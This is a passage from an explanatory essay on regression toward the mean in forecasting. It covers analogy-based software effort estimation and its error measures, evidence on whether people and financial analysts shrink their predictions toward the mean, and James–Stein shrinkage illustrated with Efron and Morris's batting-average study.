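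A gain in accuracy can be useful even when its standardised effect is small. The standardised effect is the gain divided by the spread of errors across projects, which is wide because projects differ so much in size. On one of the two data sets, the Atkinson set of 16 projects, the correction cut the mean absolute error by 12%, from 331.6 to 291.6. Shepperd and MacDonell describe a similar case in the Desharnais data, where choosing better features for finding analogues cut the mean absolute error by a fifth, from 2,265 hours to 1,794, but the standardised effect was only 0.18.

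A gain of this size is hard to confirm with so few projects. Shepperd and colleagues calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of a repeat study 19 times out of 20 if the two studies differ only by sampling error. The interval ran from −0.78 to 1.02, so a repeat study could find that the correction made estimates much worse or much better without contradicting the original. Shepperd and colleagues say that the 2005 study had been judged to contradict the original, and argue that it should count as confirmation. But nearly any result would count as confirmation by this standard, so the 2005 study adds little evidence that the correction works.

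The interval is probably too wide, though. Both methods estimated the same projects, so a project that was hard to estimate would usually have raised both errors. But the interval's width matches the standard formula for comparing two methods on different projects, with 18 projects per method in one study and 20 in the other. If the two methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would shrink to roughly −0.3 to 0.5, which still includes zero.

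The independence of the 2005 team matters because researchers seem to confirm their own results more often than other people's. Shepperd and colleagues reviewed replications in two fields, effort prediction and pair programming. Teams that included one of the original researchers confirmed 44 of the 52 findings on which they reached a clear verdict, while independent teams confirmed 7 of 18. Bias could explain the difference, or outsiders may lack details they need to repeat a study exactly.

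### Why low estimates score well

The 2003 and 2012 papers relied mainly on mean relative error, which favours low estimates. Shepperd and MacDonell's example of two projects that took 10 and 100 hours shows how strong this bias can be. If the projects look identical beforehand, the estimator has to give both the same estimate.

| Estimate for both projects | Mean absolute error | Mean relative error |
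|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 45 hours | 45% |
| 55 hours | 45 hours | 248% |
| 100 hours | 45 hours | 450% |

If a 10-hour project and a 100-hour project are given the same estimate, any estimate from 10 to 100 hours gives the same mean absolute error. But each hour added to the estimate raises the short project's relative error by 10 percentage points and lowers the long project's by only 1, so an estimate of 10 hours gives the lowest mean relative error.

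The same thing happens with more realistic data. Suppose the effort of similar-looking projects follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of s in natural logarithms. The estimate with the lowest expected relative error is then

median effort × e^(−s²).

If s is 0.5, about two-thirds of the projects take between 61% and 165% of the median effort. The best-scoring estimate is 78% of the median and 69% of the average. A company that used it for every project would need about 45% more hours in total than it planned.

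Relative error can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Shepperd and MacDonell re-examined a 1997 comparison on 18 telecommunications projects, which had concluded that estimation by analogy was better than regression. Analogy had a mean relative error of 39%, against 86% for regression. But regression had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 124.7 against 136.0, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. For one project, the analogy method estimated an effort of 123 when the actual effort was 992. That miss accounts for more than a third of the method's total absolute error, but only about an eighth of its total relative error.

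Shepperd and Cartwright avoided this problem by basing their statistical tests on absolute error. On the Atkinson set, the correction improved both measures, and the mean relative error fell from 99% to 84%.

### No better than guessing

Beating the uncorrected analogue means little if the analogue was useless to begin with. To check this, Shepperd and MacDonell compared both methods with random guessing on the Atkinson set. The guess for each project is the actual effort of another project in the set, picked at random. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times and expressed each method's result as its standardised accuracy:

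standardised accuracy = 100% × (1 − mean absolute error of the method / mean absolute error of guessing).

A score of 0% means that the method is no better than guessing, and 100% means that its estimates are perfect.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean relative error | Standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest analogue, uncorrected | 331.6 | 99% | −17% |
| Closest analogue, corrected | 291.6 | 84% | −3% |
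| Random guessing, median run | 283.0 | 86% | 0% |
| Random guessing, threshold for the best 5% of runs | 210.8 | 57% | 26% |

Both methods had larger absolute errors than a typical run of guesses. The corrected estimates appear slightly better than guessing on relative error, so a reader who saw only that measure might think the correction worked.

The data give no sign that either method could predict effort in this set, but they don't show that the methods are truly worse than guessing. Judging by the threshold for the best 5%, the mean absolute errors of the guessing runs had a standard deviation of about 44, so the corrected estimates were well within the normal range and the uncorrected ones were only about one standard deviation worse than the median run.

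Guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. Shepperd and MacDonell write that over many runs it converges on using the sample mean. The average guess does converge on the mean, but guessing can still have a larger average error than predicting the mean. Suppose three projects took 100, 200 and 600 hours. Using one project's effort as the guess for another gives errors of 100, 400 or 500 hours, which average 333. Predicting each project from the mean of the other two gives errors of 300, 150 and 450 hours, which average 300.

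The mean of the other projects can never do worse than guessing on this measure, because averaging the guesses before measuring the error lets overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. For 16 projects whose effort follows a bell curve, the mean's error is about 27% lower than that of guessing. On the Atkinson set that would be about 207, far below the 291.6 of the corrected analogues. The median of the other projects would often do even better, since it minimizes the average absolute distance to a set of numbers.

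Shepperd and MacDonell warn against concluding that analogies or the correction are poor methods in general. Both sets of estimates multiplied the new project's size by a rate taken from past projects, which Shepperd and MacDonell call a non-standard form of estimation by analogy. This method assumes that effort is proportional to size. Random guessing ignores size, so its success here suggests that scaling by size made the estimates less accurate.

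If so, the correction moves hours per function point toward their mean but does not move effort toward its mean. Even with a shrinkage weight of zero, a project three times the average size gets three times the estimate of an average-sized project. When size predicts effort poorly, that estimate is too extreme. A least-squares line avoids this because its slope depends on the correlation between size and effort.

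In other data sets, analogies do beat guessing. Standard estimation by analogy had a standardised accuracy of about 50% on the 18 telecommunications projects and 45% on the Desharnais set. These versions reused the analogues' total effort instead of their hours per function point, so some of their advantage over guessing may only reflect that large projects take longer than small ones.

### Eight methods compared

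By 2012 researchers had proposed several other ways to turn analogues into estimates, and published comparisons disagreed about which was best. Azzeh tested eight of them on seven data sets that year. According to Phannachitta and colleagues' summary in *LSA-X*, scaling by size was often significantly better than any other method, but no method was best on every data set. The regression correction was most often the most accurate on medium-sized data sets that divided into coherent groups.

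Phannachitta, Keung and colleagues (2016), in *A stability assessment of solution adaptation techniques for analogy-based software effort estimation*, then compared the same eight methods on 12 public data sets with 951 projects in all. The methods fall into three groups:

- The correction and two forms of size scaling use the size of the new project. Size scaling multiplies it by the analogues' hours per unit of size, without any pull toward a mean. One form uses a single measure of size and the other averages several.
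- Two simpler methods average the analogues' total effort and make no adjustment for size. One of them gives closer analogues more weight.
- Three more complex methods use every available feature of the projects. One weights analogues by their similarity, one uses a genetic algorithm, which searches for a good formula by trial and selection, and one uses a neural network.

Phannachitta and colleagues combined each method with four ways of choosing the features used to find analogues, which gave 32 variants. They predicted each project from the others in its data set, using the number of analogues that best fitted those other projects. They used five error measures and left out mean relative error. Two were the mean and median absolute error, and the other three measured the spread of the errors in the original units, relative to project size, and on a logarithmic scale.

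They then tested whether the errors of each pair of variants differed significantly on each measure and data set. If they did, the better variant scored a win and the other a loss; otherwise, both scored a tie. Each variant had 1,860 comparisons (31 other variants × five measures × 12 data sets).

The four variants with the correction ranked highest. The table shows wins minus losses for them and for the two forms of size scaling.

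| How features were chosen | Correction | Scaling by one size measure | Scaling by several size measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 373 | 325 | 278 |
| Adding features one at a time | 428 | 264 | 232 |
| Adding and removing features by statistical significance | 336 | 220 | 262 |
| Combining features into a few new ones (principal components) | 449 | 180 | 252 |
| Average | 396.5 | 247.25 | 256 |

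The other five methods averaged between −36 and −282. The genetic algorithm was second from last, although it had the best average result in Azzeh's study. The results may differ partly because Azzeh tuned the algorithm using mean relative error and the share of estimates within 25% of the actual effort, while Phannachitta and colleagues used mean absolute error.

Phannachitta and colleagues recommend the correction for general use, but they agree with the 2005 replication's warning that it is unsuitable when the correlation between analogues and results is negative, because the formula then moves the estimate past the mean. In the earlier example, where the analogues averaged 5.7 hours per function point and the group averaged 17.5, a correlation of −0.3 would give an estimate of 21.0, which is slower than average even though the analogues were unusually fast.

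### What the lead over size scaling measures

The correction beat scaling by one size measure, 396.5 to 247.25. This is the closest comparison for judging the correction's value because both methods use the same analogues' effort and size, but they differ in more than the adjustment toward the mean.

The correction also used information that size scaling did not. Eight of the 12 data sets include at least one categorical feature, such as the type of project. In these, Phannachitta and colleagues grouped the projects by one such feature and pulled each estimate toward the mean of its group. As the 2003 data showed, a good grouping can improve estimates even if the analogues within a group have no predictive value. The correction also averages the analogues' hours per unit of size, while size scaling divides their total effort by their total size. To isolate the effect of pulling estimates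 toward the mean, researchers would have to keep the analogues, the grouping and the averaging the same and change only the shrinkage weight.

The scores are also a poor measure of how many hours the correction saves. A win counts the same whether the error falls by 5% or by half. Whether a gain counts as a win depends partly on the number of projects, which ranged from 12 to 499 across the data sets. Because all five measures use the same estimates, one real difference can count as up to five wins.

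The test also compares the two sets of errors as if they came from different projects, so it can miss a consistent, useful gain. If the correction cut the error on every project by 10%, the test would probably record a tie, because errors vary by far more than 10% from project to project.

Each variant was compared with 31 others, only four of which scaled by a single size measure. Most of the correction's lead could therefore come from doing better against weaker methods, such as the neural network, rather than from beating size scaling directly. On average, the corrected variants won 830 comparisons and lost 433, while the size-scaling variants won 685 and lost 438, so nearly all of the lead comes from more wins and fewer ties.

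The two forms of size scaling indicate roughly how much the scores can vary for minor reasons. Nine of the 12 data sets have only one measure of size, so the two forms are identical on them. With principal components, differences on the other three sets make the two forms' scores differ by 72 points, about half the correction's average lead. With all features, the correction is 48 points ahead of scaling by one size measure, which is 47 points ahead of the other form.

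Even the order of the top variants depends on the ranking method. Phannachitta and colleagues also ranked the variants on each error measure by wins, by losses and by the difference between the two, which gave 15 rankings. The variant with the highest total score had an average rank of 5.1 across them. Size scaling with all features averaged 7.7, which was better than the 8.5 of the lowest-ranked variant with the correction.

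Similar problems have affected research on analogies from the beginning. Shepperd (2025), in *Estimating software project effort using analogies*, looks back on the 1997 paper with Chris Schofield that turned the method into a formal procedure. They compared analogies with regression on nine data sets and two error measures, using what Shepperd now calls "something akin to vote counting". They chose one of the measures, mean relative error, mainly because other researchers used it. Shepperd now recommends reporting the size of each effect with a confidence interval.

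Shepperd also notes that software work has changed greatly since the 1990s. Many teams now develop software in short cycles, and fewer projects have a fixed scope that someone could estimate at the start. Many of the records used in these tests are much older, and one of the 12 data sets consists of IBM projects from the 1970s.

### The opposite order on 19 data sets

Phannachitta and colleagues published the LSA-X paper a few months before the comparison on 12 data sets appeared. It tested the same eight methods and a new one on 19 data sets, and the correction scored below size scaling.

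The new method, LSA-X, is meant to account for why an analogue was fast or slow. It scales the estimate by size and by the feature that correlates most closely with hours per unit of size, such as how reliable the software has to be. Suppose an analogue took 400 hours, and the new program is half as large and needs half the reliability score. Scaling by size alone gives an estimate of 200 hours, and LSA-X gives 100. The regression correction doesn't account for why an analogue was unusually fast or slow, so it moves the estimate toward the average.

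The table shows average wins minus losses per data set, out of a possible 175. It groups the data sets by how closely the chosen feature correlated with hours per unit of size.

| Method | Correlation below 0.30 (6 data sets) | Correlation of 0.30 or more (13 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling by one size measure | 22.17 | 36.46 |
| Regression correction | 21.38 | 30.21 |
| LSA-X | −33.08 | 41.67 |

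LSA-X did best where it had a useful feature and very badly elsewhere. The method assumes that hours per unit of size are proportional to the chosen feature, however weak the correlation, so it does not allow for regression toward the mean. In the largest data set the correlation was 0.01, so the feature should have had almost no effect on the estimates. LSA-X applied it in full and averaged 5 wins, against 38 for size scaling. The results support the principle that a weak predictor should move an estimate only slightly, even though this particular correction did not beat plain size scaling.

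The correction had more wins than size scaling on six data sets, fewer on 11, and the same number on two. These 19 tests are not independent, because three of the data sets are large collections and nine others are parts of them. One collection, the Desharnais projects, is divided into three parts by programming environment. The correction won more often than size scaling in each part but less often in the whole collection. The other two collections do not show this pattern.

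The two studies share most of their data and methods, so it is hard to explain why they rank the methods differently. Using principal components to find analogues gave the correction its best score in the comparison on 12 data sets but its worst in the LSA-X study, where it averaged about 21 per data set, against 29 to 31 for the other ways of choosing features. About 60% of comparisons were significant in the first study but fewer than a quarter in the second, although both used a 5% threshold and a similar test. Adding seven data sets could hardly cause such a large change, so the researchers may not have applied the tests in the same way. Both studies report results as counts of wins and losses, so readers cannot check how many hours the correction saved or added on any data set.

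## Do people already allow for it when they forecast?

Adjusting an estimate toward the mean helps only if the estimator has not already done so. A method that copies the closest analogue never includes this adjustment, but a person might make it. For example, a manager who remembers that last year's fastest team was unusually lucky will probably plan for a slower project next time. In laboratory experiments, people who predicted from a brief impression adjusted little or not at all. Software experts and financial analysts seem to adjust somewhat, but the evidence doesn't show that they adjust by the right amount.

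### Matching the prediction to the impression

Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, asked three groups of people to predict the grade-point averages of ten imaginary students. Every group saw the same ten percentile scores but read a different description of what they measured. The first group read that the scores were the students' percentile ranks for that year's grades, so they only had to convert one scale into another. The second read that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person could score very differently depending on mood and sleep. The third read that they came from a test of sense of humour, which the instructions described as a poor guide to grades.

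| What the scores measured | People | SD of predicted averages | Rise in predicted average per 10 percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 32 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Mental concentration | 37 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Sense of humour | 35 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Predictions from an unreliable test were almost as spread out as conversions of actual grades, when they should have been much closer together. The third group, which predicted from sense of humour, made less extreme predictions, but the slope of its predictions was still about three-quarters of the slope for the first group, which converted actual grades. That would be right only if sense of humour had a correlation of more than 0.7 with grades.

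Kahneman and Tversky argue that people don't allow for regression because they predict the outcome that best matches their impression. An editor who ranks a manuscript in the top 5% will predict sales in the top 5%, even if the editor knows that book sales are hard to predict.

If people don't allow for regression, their predictions should be as extreme as their judgements of the evidence. To test this, Kahneman and Tversky gave two groups the same counsellor's descriptions of college freshmen. For each description, one group judged what percentage of the class had descriptions that suggested higher ability. The other group predicted where the student would rank in the class at the end of the year. When the descriptions were five adjectives long, the judgements had a standard deviation of 25.7 percentile points and the predictions 24.0. With longer reports, the figures were 22.2 and 21.4.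 Neither difference was statistically significant, although the predictions should have been less spread out than the judgements, because a year's grades depend on much more than a counsellor's first impression.

Experienced assessors in the Israeli army also failed to allow for regression. They predicted the final grades of more than 200 candidates for officer training, and their predictions had almost the same distribution as the actual grades, except that they predicted too few failures. They had seen research showing that their predictions correlated only 0.2 to 0.4 with the results. With correlations that low, the best linear forecasts would have varied only 20% to 40% as much as the actual grades.

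Knowing that predictions are inaccurate seems to affect people's confidence more than their predictions. In another experiment, participants read sketches of five schoolboys and ranked the fields that each might later study. Some participants learned that such predictions are right 55% of the time, and others 27%. The second group was less confident in its first choices, giving them an average probability of 0.56, compared with 0.70 in the first group. It should also have relied more on how common each field was, but the average correlation between its members' rankings and the fields' popularity was only 0.16, compared with 0.13 in the first group.

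### Software experts and students

Jørgensen and colleagues examined whether experts allow for regression toward the mean when they estimate software effort. They compared how widely the estimates and the actual effort varied in two sets of records that contained both.

| Jobs | SD of actual effort | SD of estimates | Estimates narrower by | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 medium to large development projects | 2,500 hours | 2,100 hours | 17% | 0.19 |
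| 104 maintenance tasks | 11,200 hours | 7,900 hours | 30% | 0.24 |

Jørgensen and colleagues concluded that experts do allow for regression, whether or not they know the formula. For example, a project leader may know why a similar project went unusually well, or may consider typical projects as well as similar ones. They also noted that the less accurate set of estimates had the narrower spread, as the theory predicts, although two data sets are too few to establish a pattern.

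A narrower spread can have other causes. If the experts had simply underestimated every project by 17%, the standard deviation of their estimates would also have been 17% below that of the actual effort, even if they hadn't moved any estimate toward a mean. The second data set may also depend heavily on a few tasks. A standard deviation can't exceed about half the range, so the largest of these 104 tasks must have taken at least 22,000 hours.

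Unbiased estimates may vary less than actual results just because the estimators' errors are smaller than the effects of luck. In the earlier example of 27 hypothetical projects, luck changed the actual effort by up to 100 hours either way. Suppose the estimates are now equally often 50 hours too low, exactly right or 50 hours too high. The standard deviation is 91 hours for the estimates and 115 for the actual effort, so the estimates vary 21% less although nobody has adjusted them. They are still too extreme, because their correlation with the actual effort is 0.63 and the best linear forecasts would therefore vary 37% less than the actual effort.

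The best linear forecasts have a standard deviation equal to the standard deviation of the results times the correlation between forecasts and results. The experts therefore allowed for regression by the right amount if their estimates had a correlation with actual effort of 0.83 in the first data set and 0.70 in the second. The paper doesn't report either correlation, so the table shows the shrinkage weight the estimates would still need at various correlations. This weight is the correlation divided by the ratio of the estimates' standard deviation to that of actual effort.

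| Correlation between estimates and actual effort | Weight still needed, development projects | Weight still needed, maintenance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.36 |

Without knowing the correlations, we can't rule out that the estimates are still too extreme (a weight below 1) or too cautious (a weight above 1).

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 38 software engineering students at the University of Oslo. The students estimated the speed of an invented project after seeing the two most similar past projects, which had produced 300 and 1,100 lines of code per person-month, an average of 700. They were also told that the ten past projects with the same platform and complexity averaged 1,000 lines, and that all 100 projects in the database averaged 2,000.

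| Basis of the estimate | Students | Average estimate (lines per person-month) |
|---|---|---|
| The two closest analogues | 8 | 750 |
| The two closest, with a small move toward the ten | 1 | 800 |
| The ten, with a small adjustment for the slowest analogue | 7 | 886 |
| The average of the ten | 17 | 1,029 |
| The ten, with a move toward all 100 | 5 | 1,720 |

Thirty of the 38 students moved their estimates toward a mean, but 22 of them gave the two closest analogues no weight. Giving them no weight is correct only if those analogues predict nothing beyond what the group average does. The students had no information about this when they made their estimates, so the problem had no right answer.

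Jørgensen and colleagues then asked the students whether it would matter if estimates based on the two or three most similar projects had been very inaccurate in the past. Of the eight students who had used only the two closest analogues, seven kept their estimates, even though the researchers thought the question was somewhat leading. Like Kahneman and Tversky's participants, these seven didn't connect a method's accuracy with how extreme its predictions should be.

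The other students may have done better partly because the problem gave them the group averages, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's participants had to think of the average grade for themselves. The Oslo experiment shows that most students will use a mean if someone gives them one, which is easier than realising that they need it.

### Learning from feedback

Kahneman and Tversky's participants made few predictions and never found out whether they were right. *Coherence and correspondence in the psychological analysis of numerical predictions* (Ganzach, 2009) reviews experiments that give participants many trials with feedback. On each trial, participants see the value of a predictor, predict the outcome and then learn the true result. The researchers fit a line to each person's predictions and compare its slope with the correct one.

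In some of these experiments, people saw the predictor as a percentile score or a bar graph, which makes it easy to see how extreme a value is and to make an equally extreme prediction. Their first predictions were about as extreme as the predictor, or more so. With practice, the slope relating their predictions to the predictor fell toward the correct one.

Other experiments made the average outcome easy to notice. When outcomes ranged from −26 to 26, with a mean of zero, people's first predictions were too close to the mean. When the same outcomes were shifted to run from 36 to 88, people's first predictions were too extreme. Feedback brought the slope of both groups' predictions closer to the correct one.

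These results may explain some of the disagreement between the earlier studies. Kahneman and Tversky used percentile scores, gave no feedback and found predictions that were too extreme. The Oslo students, who saw the averages, mostly moved their predictions toward them. The software experts had probably estimated many projects and seen at least some of the results.

But the Israeli assessors show that experience alone is not enough. Jørgensen and colleagues write that many software professionals learn little from experience because they get poor feedback, so feedback is only a possible explanation for the experts' narrower estimates.

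People can also learn to make moderate predictions without understanding regression. In an experiment by Ganzach and David Krantz, one group alternated between predicting from two predictors and from one. Its predictions from one predictor were less extreme than those of a group that had only ever seen one. Ganzach's explanation is that people average the predictors and assume a missing one has its typical value. Suppose someone gives two predictors equal weight and sees only one, which is two standard deviations above the mean. Averaging it with a typical value for the other gives a prediction one standard deviation above the mean.

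People who had learned to make moderate predictions of students' grades did not do the same when predicting salaries. Feedback made people's predictions less extreme but had little effect on how consistently they used the predictor, so they hardly improved at ranking cases from low to high.

Kahneman and Tversky noted a different problem with feedback. People who see many outcomes tend to reproduce the scatter by giving different predictions for the same value of the predictor. Their average prediction for each value may be correct, but the variation around it adds error. If the predictions vary as much as the outcomes do, and independently of them, the average squared error is twice what it would be if the person always predicted the average outcome for that value.

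### Security analysts' earnings forecasts

Financial analysts forecast the same companies' earnings every year and see the results. In *Do Analysts Overreact?*, De Bondt and Thaler (2002) explain how Kahneman and Tversky's experiments led them to study such forecasts. De Bondt and Thaler had found that shares that did very badly for three to five years tended to do well afterwards, and they suspected that investors had not expected the companies' earnings to recover.

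In 1990 they tested whether analysts' forecasts of earnings per share were too extreme. They fitted the line

actual change in earnings = a + b × forecast change in earnings,

where both changes start from the previous year's earnings. If b is below 1, the forecast changes are too large. De Bondt (1992), in *Earnings Forecasts and Share Price Reversals*, reprints the results. The last two columns of the table follow from the slope and the correlation.

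| Forecast horizon | Slope b | Correlation between forecast and actual change | SD of forecast changes, as a share of actual | Share that would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.65 | 0.47 | 72% | 47% |
| Two years | 0.46 | 0.26 | 58% | 26% |

The forecast changes varied 28% and 42% less than the actual ones but were still much too extreme. The software experts' estimates, which varied 17% and 30% less than the actual effort, may also have been too extreme.

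However, a slope below 1 doesn't prove that analysts ignored regression toward the mean. An analyst who ignored it completely would forecast no change from last year's earnings. An analyst who forecast too large a change may have expected too much of a return to normal.

De Bondt's own data suggest that this happened. He sorted companies into five groups by how much growth analysts forecast for the year, then indexed each group's earnings relative to those of all companies, with the index set at 100 five years before the forecast year. In the group with the lowest forecast growth, the index had reached 134 in the year before the forecast and then fell to 106. In the group with the highest forecast growth, it had dropped to 53 and then rose to 84. Analysts had therefore expected more normal years to follow unusual ones, and De Bondt concludes that they "overadjust" for this.

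That conclusion fits the optimistic forecasts better than the pessimistic ones. When analysts predicted a fall in earnings, earnings tended to fall even more than predicted, which De Bondt attributes to general optimism. In their five-year growth forecasts, analysts were most optimistic about companies whose profits had already been rising, and those companies then did worse. De Bondt didn't have enough earnings data to test how accurate these forecasts were.

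Other researchers disputed that analysts overreact to earnings. In *Individual Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, Kenourgios and Pavlidis summarise the best-known reply, in which Jeffery Abarbanell and Victor Bernard found in 1992 that analysts responded too little to the previous year's earnings. Overreaction to those earnings therefore could not explain why the analysts' forecasts were extreme. Kenourgios and Pavlidis studied one bank's forecasts for 321 British companies from 1989 to 2002. They also found that forecast changes were too large, but they found no clear overreaction or underreaction to the previous year's change in earnings.

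Amir and Ganzach (1998), in *Overreaction and underreaction in analysts' forecasts*, show that whether forecasters allow for regression toward the mean depends on the starting point. They used median forecasts for American companies from 1976 to 1990. In the first month after a company announced its annual earnings, about 48 cents of each extra dollar of change that analysts predicted from those earnings did not occur. This excess shrank as the year went on and had disappeared by six months before the next announcement.

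The same analysts moved too little from the previous month's forecast. Ten months before the announcement, for each extra dollar by which they revised a forecast, earnings ended up a further $1.28 beyond the new forecast in the same direction. One month before, the figure was 32 cents. Amir and Ganzach suggest that analysts are reluctant to move far from a published forecast. The median forecast could also lag because it includes old forecasts, even if every analyst who makes a new one responds fully to the news.

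Optimism complicates both results. In the first month, forecasts of rising earnings were much too extreme, while forecasts of falling earnings were not extreme enough. A single slope for all companies hides this difference, and pulling every forecast change toward zero would make the forecasts of falling earnings worse.

For some purposes, it is better to compare an analyst's forecasts with those of other analysts. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average put too much weight on their private information, especially when it makes them more optimistic than the consensus. Moving their forecasts closer to a forecast based on public information would make them more accurate.

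### A five-step correction

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the 1977 report in which they corrected a forecast of book sales, Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps for an analyst to work through with an expert. Suppose a manager has to predict how far a new product will exceed its $2 million development budget.

1. Choose a reference group. Projects in different technologies may be hard to compare by cost, but Kahneman and Tversky suggest that they can often be compared by the percentage by which they overran. The company uses all its past development projects.
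2. Find out how results in the group varied. Past projects overran by 40% on average, and one in ten overran by less than 10%.
3. Ask for an intuitive estimate. The manager expects an overrun of 10%.
4. Assess how well such estimates predict results. In the company's records, the correlation between predicted and actual overruns is 0.3.
5. Move the estimate toward the group mean. The corrected overrun is 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40) = 31%.

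The expected cost rises from $2.2 million to $2.62 million. The expert sees the calculation and can accept the result, keep the original estimate or choose a figure in between.

Without records, step 4 is the hardest. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could rank two cases correctly, and also comparing the task with others whose predictability is known. An expert might think they can predict book sales better than sports commentators predict winning margins, but less well than weather forecasters predict the temperature two days ahead. Experts may choose too high a correlation, because past results seem more predictable in hindsight and successful hunches are easy to remember. With a correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the corrected overrun would be only 22%.

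The procedure also checks whether the manager has already allowed for regression. The analyst asks what share of past projects looked more promising than this one, and what share had a smaller overrun than the manager now predicts. If both answers are about one in ten, the prediction is as extreme as the manager's impression of the project, and the full correction applies.

Suppose instead that the manager thinks one project in ten looked more promising but predicts an overrun of 25%, when a third of past projects had smaller overruns. The manager has already moved part of the way toward the mean, so applying the same weight to the 25% would give 35.5%, which is too close to the average. The analyst should start from 10%, the overrun that matches the manager's impression, and will again get 31%.

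Kahneman and Tversky apply the same reasoning to the range around an estimate. Assuming, as is usual, a straight-line relation and normal distributions, the range for one case should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole group, where r is the correlation from step 4. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 95% of the group's range. If 90% of past overruns fell within a range of 100 percentage points, a manager's 90% range should be about 95 points wide, and a range of 20 points is far narrower than the records support.

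An expert may object that corrected forecasts will almost never predict an exceptional success. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that someone who predicts exceptional results from weak evidence will usually be wrong.

Kahneman and Tversky had used their procedure for correcting predictions enough to know that it was practicable, but they wrote in 1977 that it had not been systematically evaluated. Their evidence also suggested that statistical training often fails to make people allow for regression. They asked 108 psychology graduate students for a 95% range for the true IQ of a randomly chosen person who had scored 140 on a test. Because the population mean is far below 140, the range should extend further below 140 than above it. If the test had a reliability of 0.9, for example, the best estimate of the true IQ would be 136. But 73 students centred their range on 140, 24 centred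 it below 140 and 11 centred it above.

The same students also tried to explain why pilots fly worse after praise, a puzzle Kahneman had encountered while teaching flight instructors. None of them mentioned regression, although they had almost certainly studied it. Kahneman and Tversky compare such errors to optical illusions, which still look convincing to people who know about them. But they did not test students without statistical training, so the results show that training was not enough to prevent these errors, not whether it helped.

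Practice with feedback has better support, but its benefit did not carry over from grades to salaries, which suggests that estimators need feedback on the quantity they predict. A company could show its project managers their own past estimates alongside the results, and use the same records to calculate the shrinkage weight instead of asking the managers to judge it.

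## Does the correction improve forecasts outside software?

The correction usually improves forecasts outside software, but not always. Since the 1960s, statisticians in several fields have calculated shrinkage weights from records instead of relying on an expert's judgement. Their corrections have made business forecasts and predictions of batting averages and online experiment results more accurate on new data. Some of the gains are much larger than those in software, but in at least one of the best-known tests, most of the gain came from the group mean.

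### James–Stein estimation

The correction for the optimizer's curse requires knowing how much the true values vary. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a formula that doesn't need this information. Suppose someone has estimates of k different quantities, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The person also has a guess, p, about where the quantities lie. The formula is

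corrected estimate = p + (1 − (k − 2) / S) × (raw estimate − p),

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the raw estimates and p. The expression in the first pair of brackets is the shrinkage weight. With ten estimates and an S of 20, the weight is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, so an estimate 3 units above the guess moves to 1.8 units above it.

If k is at least 3, the corrected estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw ones, whatever the true values are. This holds even if the guess is bad or the quantities are unrelated.

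The formula works because random errors spread the estimates out. Each error adds an average of 1 to its estimate's squared distance from the guess, so together the errors add an average of k to S. If S is not much larger than k, most of the spread is probably noise, and the formula moves the estimates a long way toward the guess. If the guess is far from the true values, S is very large, the weight is close to 1, and the formula leaves the estimates almost unchanged.

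The size of the gain therefore depends on how close the guess is to the true values. For ten quantities, the raw estimates have an expected total squared error of 10. According to a bound in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975), the corrected estimates have an expected error of 2 if every true value equals the guess, at most 6.4 if the true values lie about one standard deviation of noise away from it, and at most 9.9 if they lie ten standard deviations away. In the last case, the gain may be too small to matter.

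When S is below k − 2, the weight becomes negative and the formula moves estimates past the guess. A negative correlation causes the same problem in estimation by analogy. Setting negative weights to zero lowers the expected total error further.

The guarantee covers only the total squared error. It doesn't extend to relative error, which most of the software tests used, or to each quantity separately. The correction can make the estimate much worse for a quantity that is very different from the others. With 18 quantities, the expected squared error for one of them can be up to 4.6 times that of its raw estimate, even though the total is lower.

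### Eighteen baseball players

Statisticians were slow to use the formula. Efron and Morris report that John Tukey said in 1972 that it would improve estimates by no more than 10% in practice. To test this, they used the formula to predict the batting averages of 18 major league baseball players. A batting average is the share of a player's official turns at bat (at-bats) that produce a hit.

Efron and Morris took the batting averages of 18 players after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season and predicted each player's average for the rest of the season, another 70 to 586 at-bats. They chose players with exactly 45 at-bats so that the estimates would be equally noisy. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be difficult for the method. They converted the averages to a scale on which chance gives every player's result a standard deviation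 of about 1, and used the average of all 18 players as the guess. Because this guess also comes from the data, k − 3 replaces k − 2 in the formula.

The resulting weight was 0.21. Correcting the raw averages reduced the total squared error by 71%, from 17.56 to 5.01. Efron and Morris note that luck also affects the averages for the rest of the season, which adds to the error of both methods, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit.

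Most of the gain came from using the group mean. Based on the published figures, predicting the same average for all 18 players gives a total squared error of 5.66. Also using each player's own record reduced this error by only 12%.

The correction improved the predictions for 15 players and made them worse for three.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Corrected | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
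| Swoboda | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.230 |
| Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.226 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |

Clemente was lucky in the first 45 at-bats, but he was also much better than the other players, so the correction lowered his forecast too far. Swoboda and Rodriguez were below average, and the correction raised their forecasts when it should have barely changed them. Munson's forecast had the largest error under both methods, but the correction halved it.

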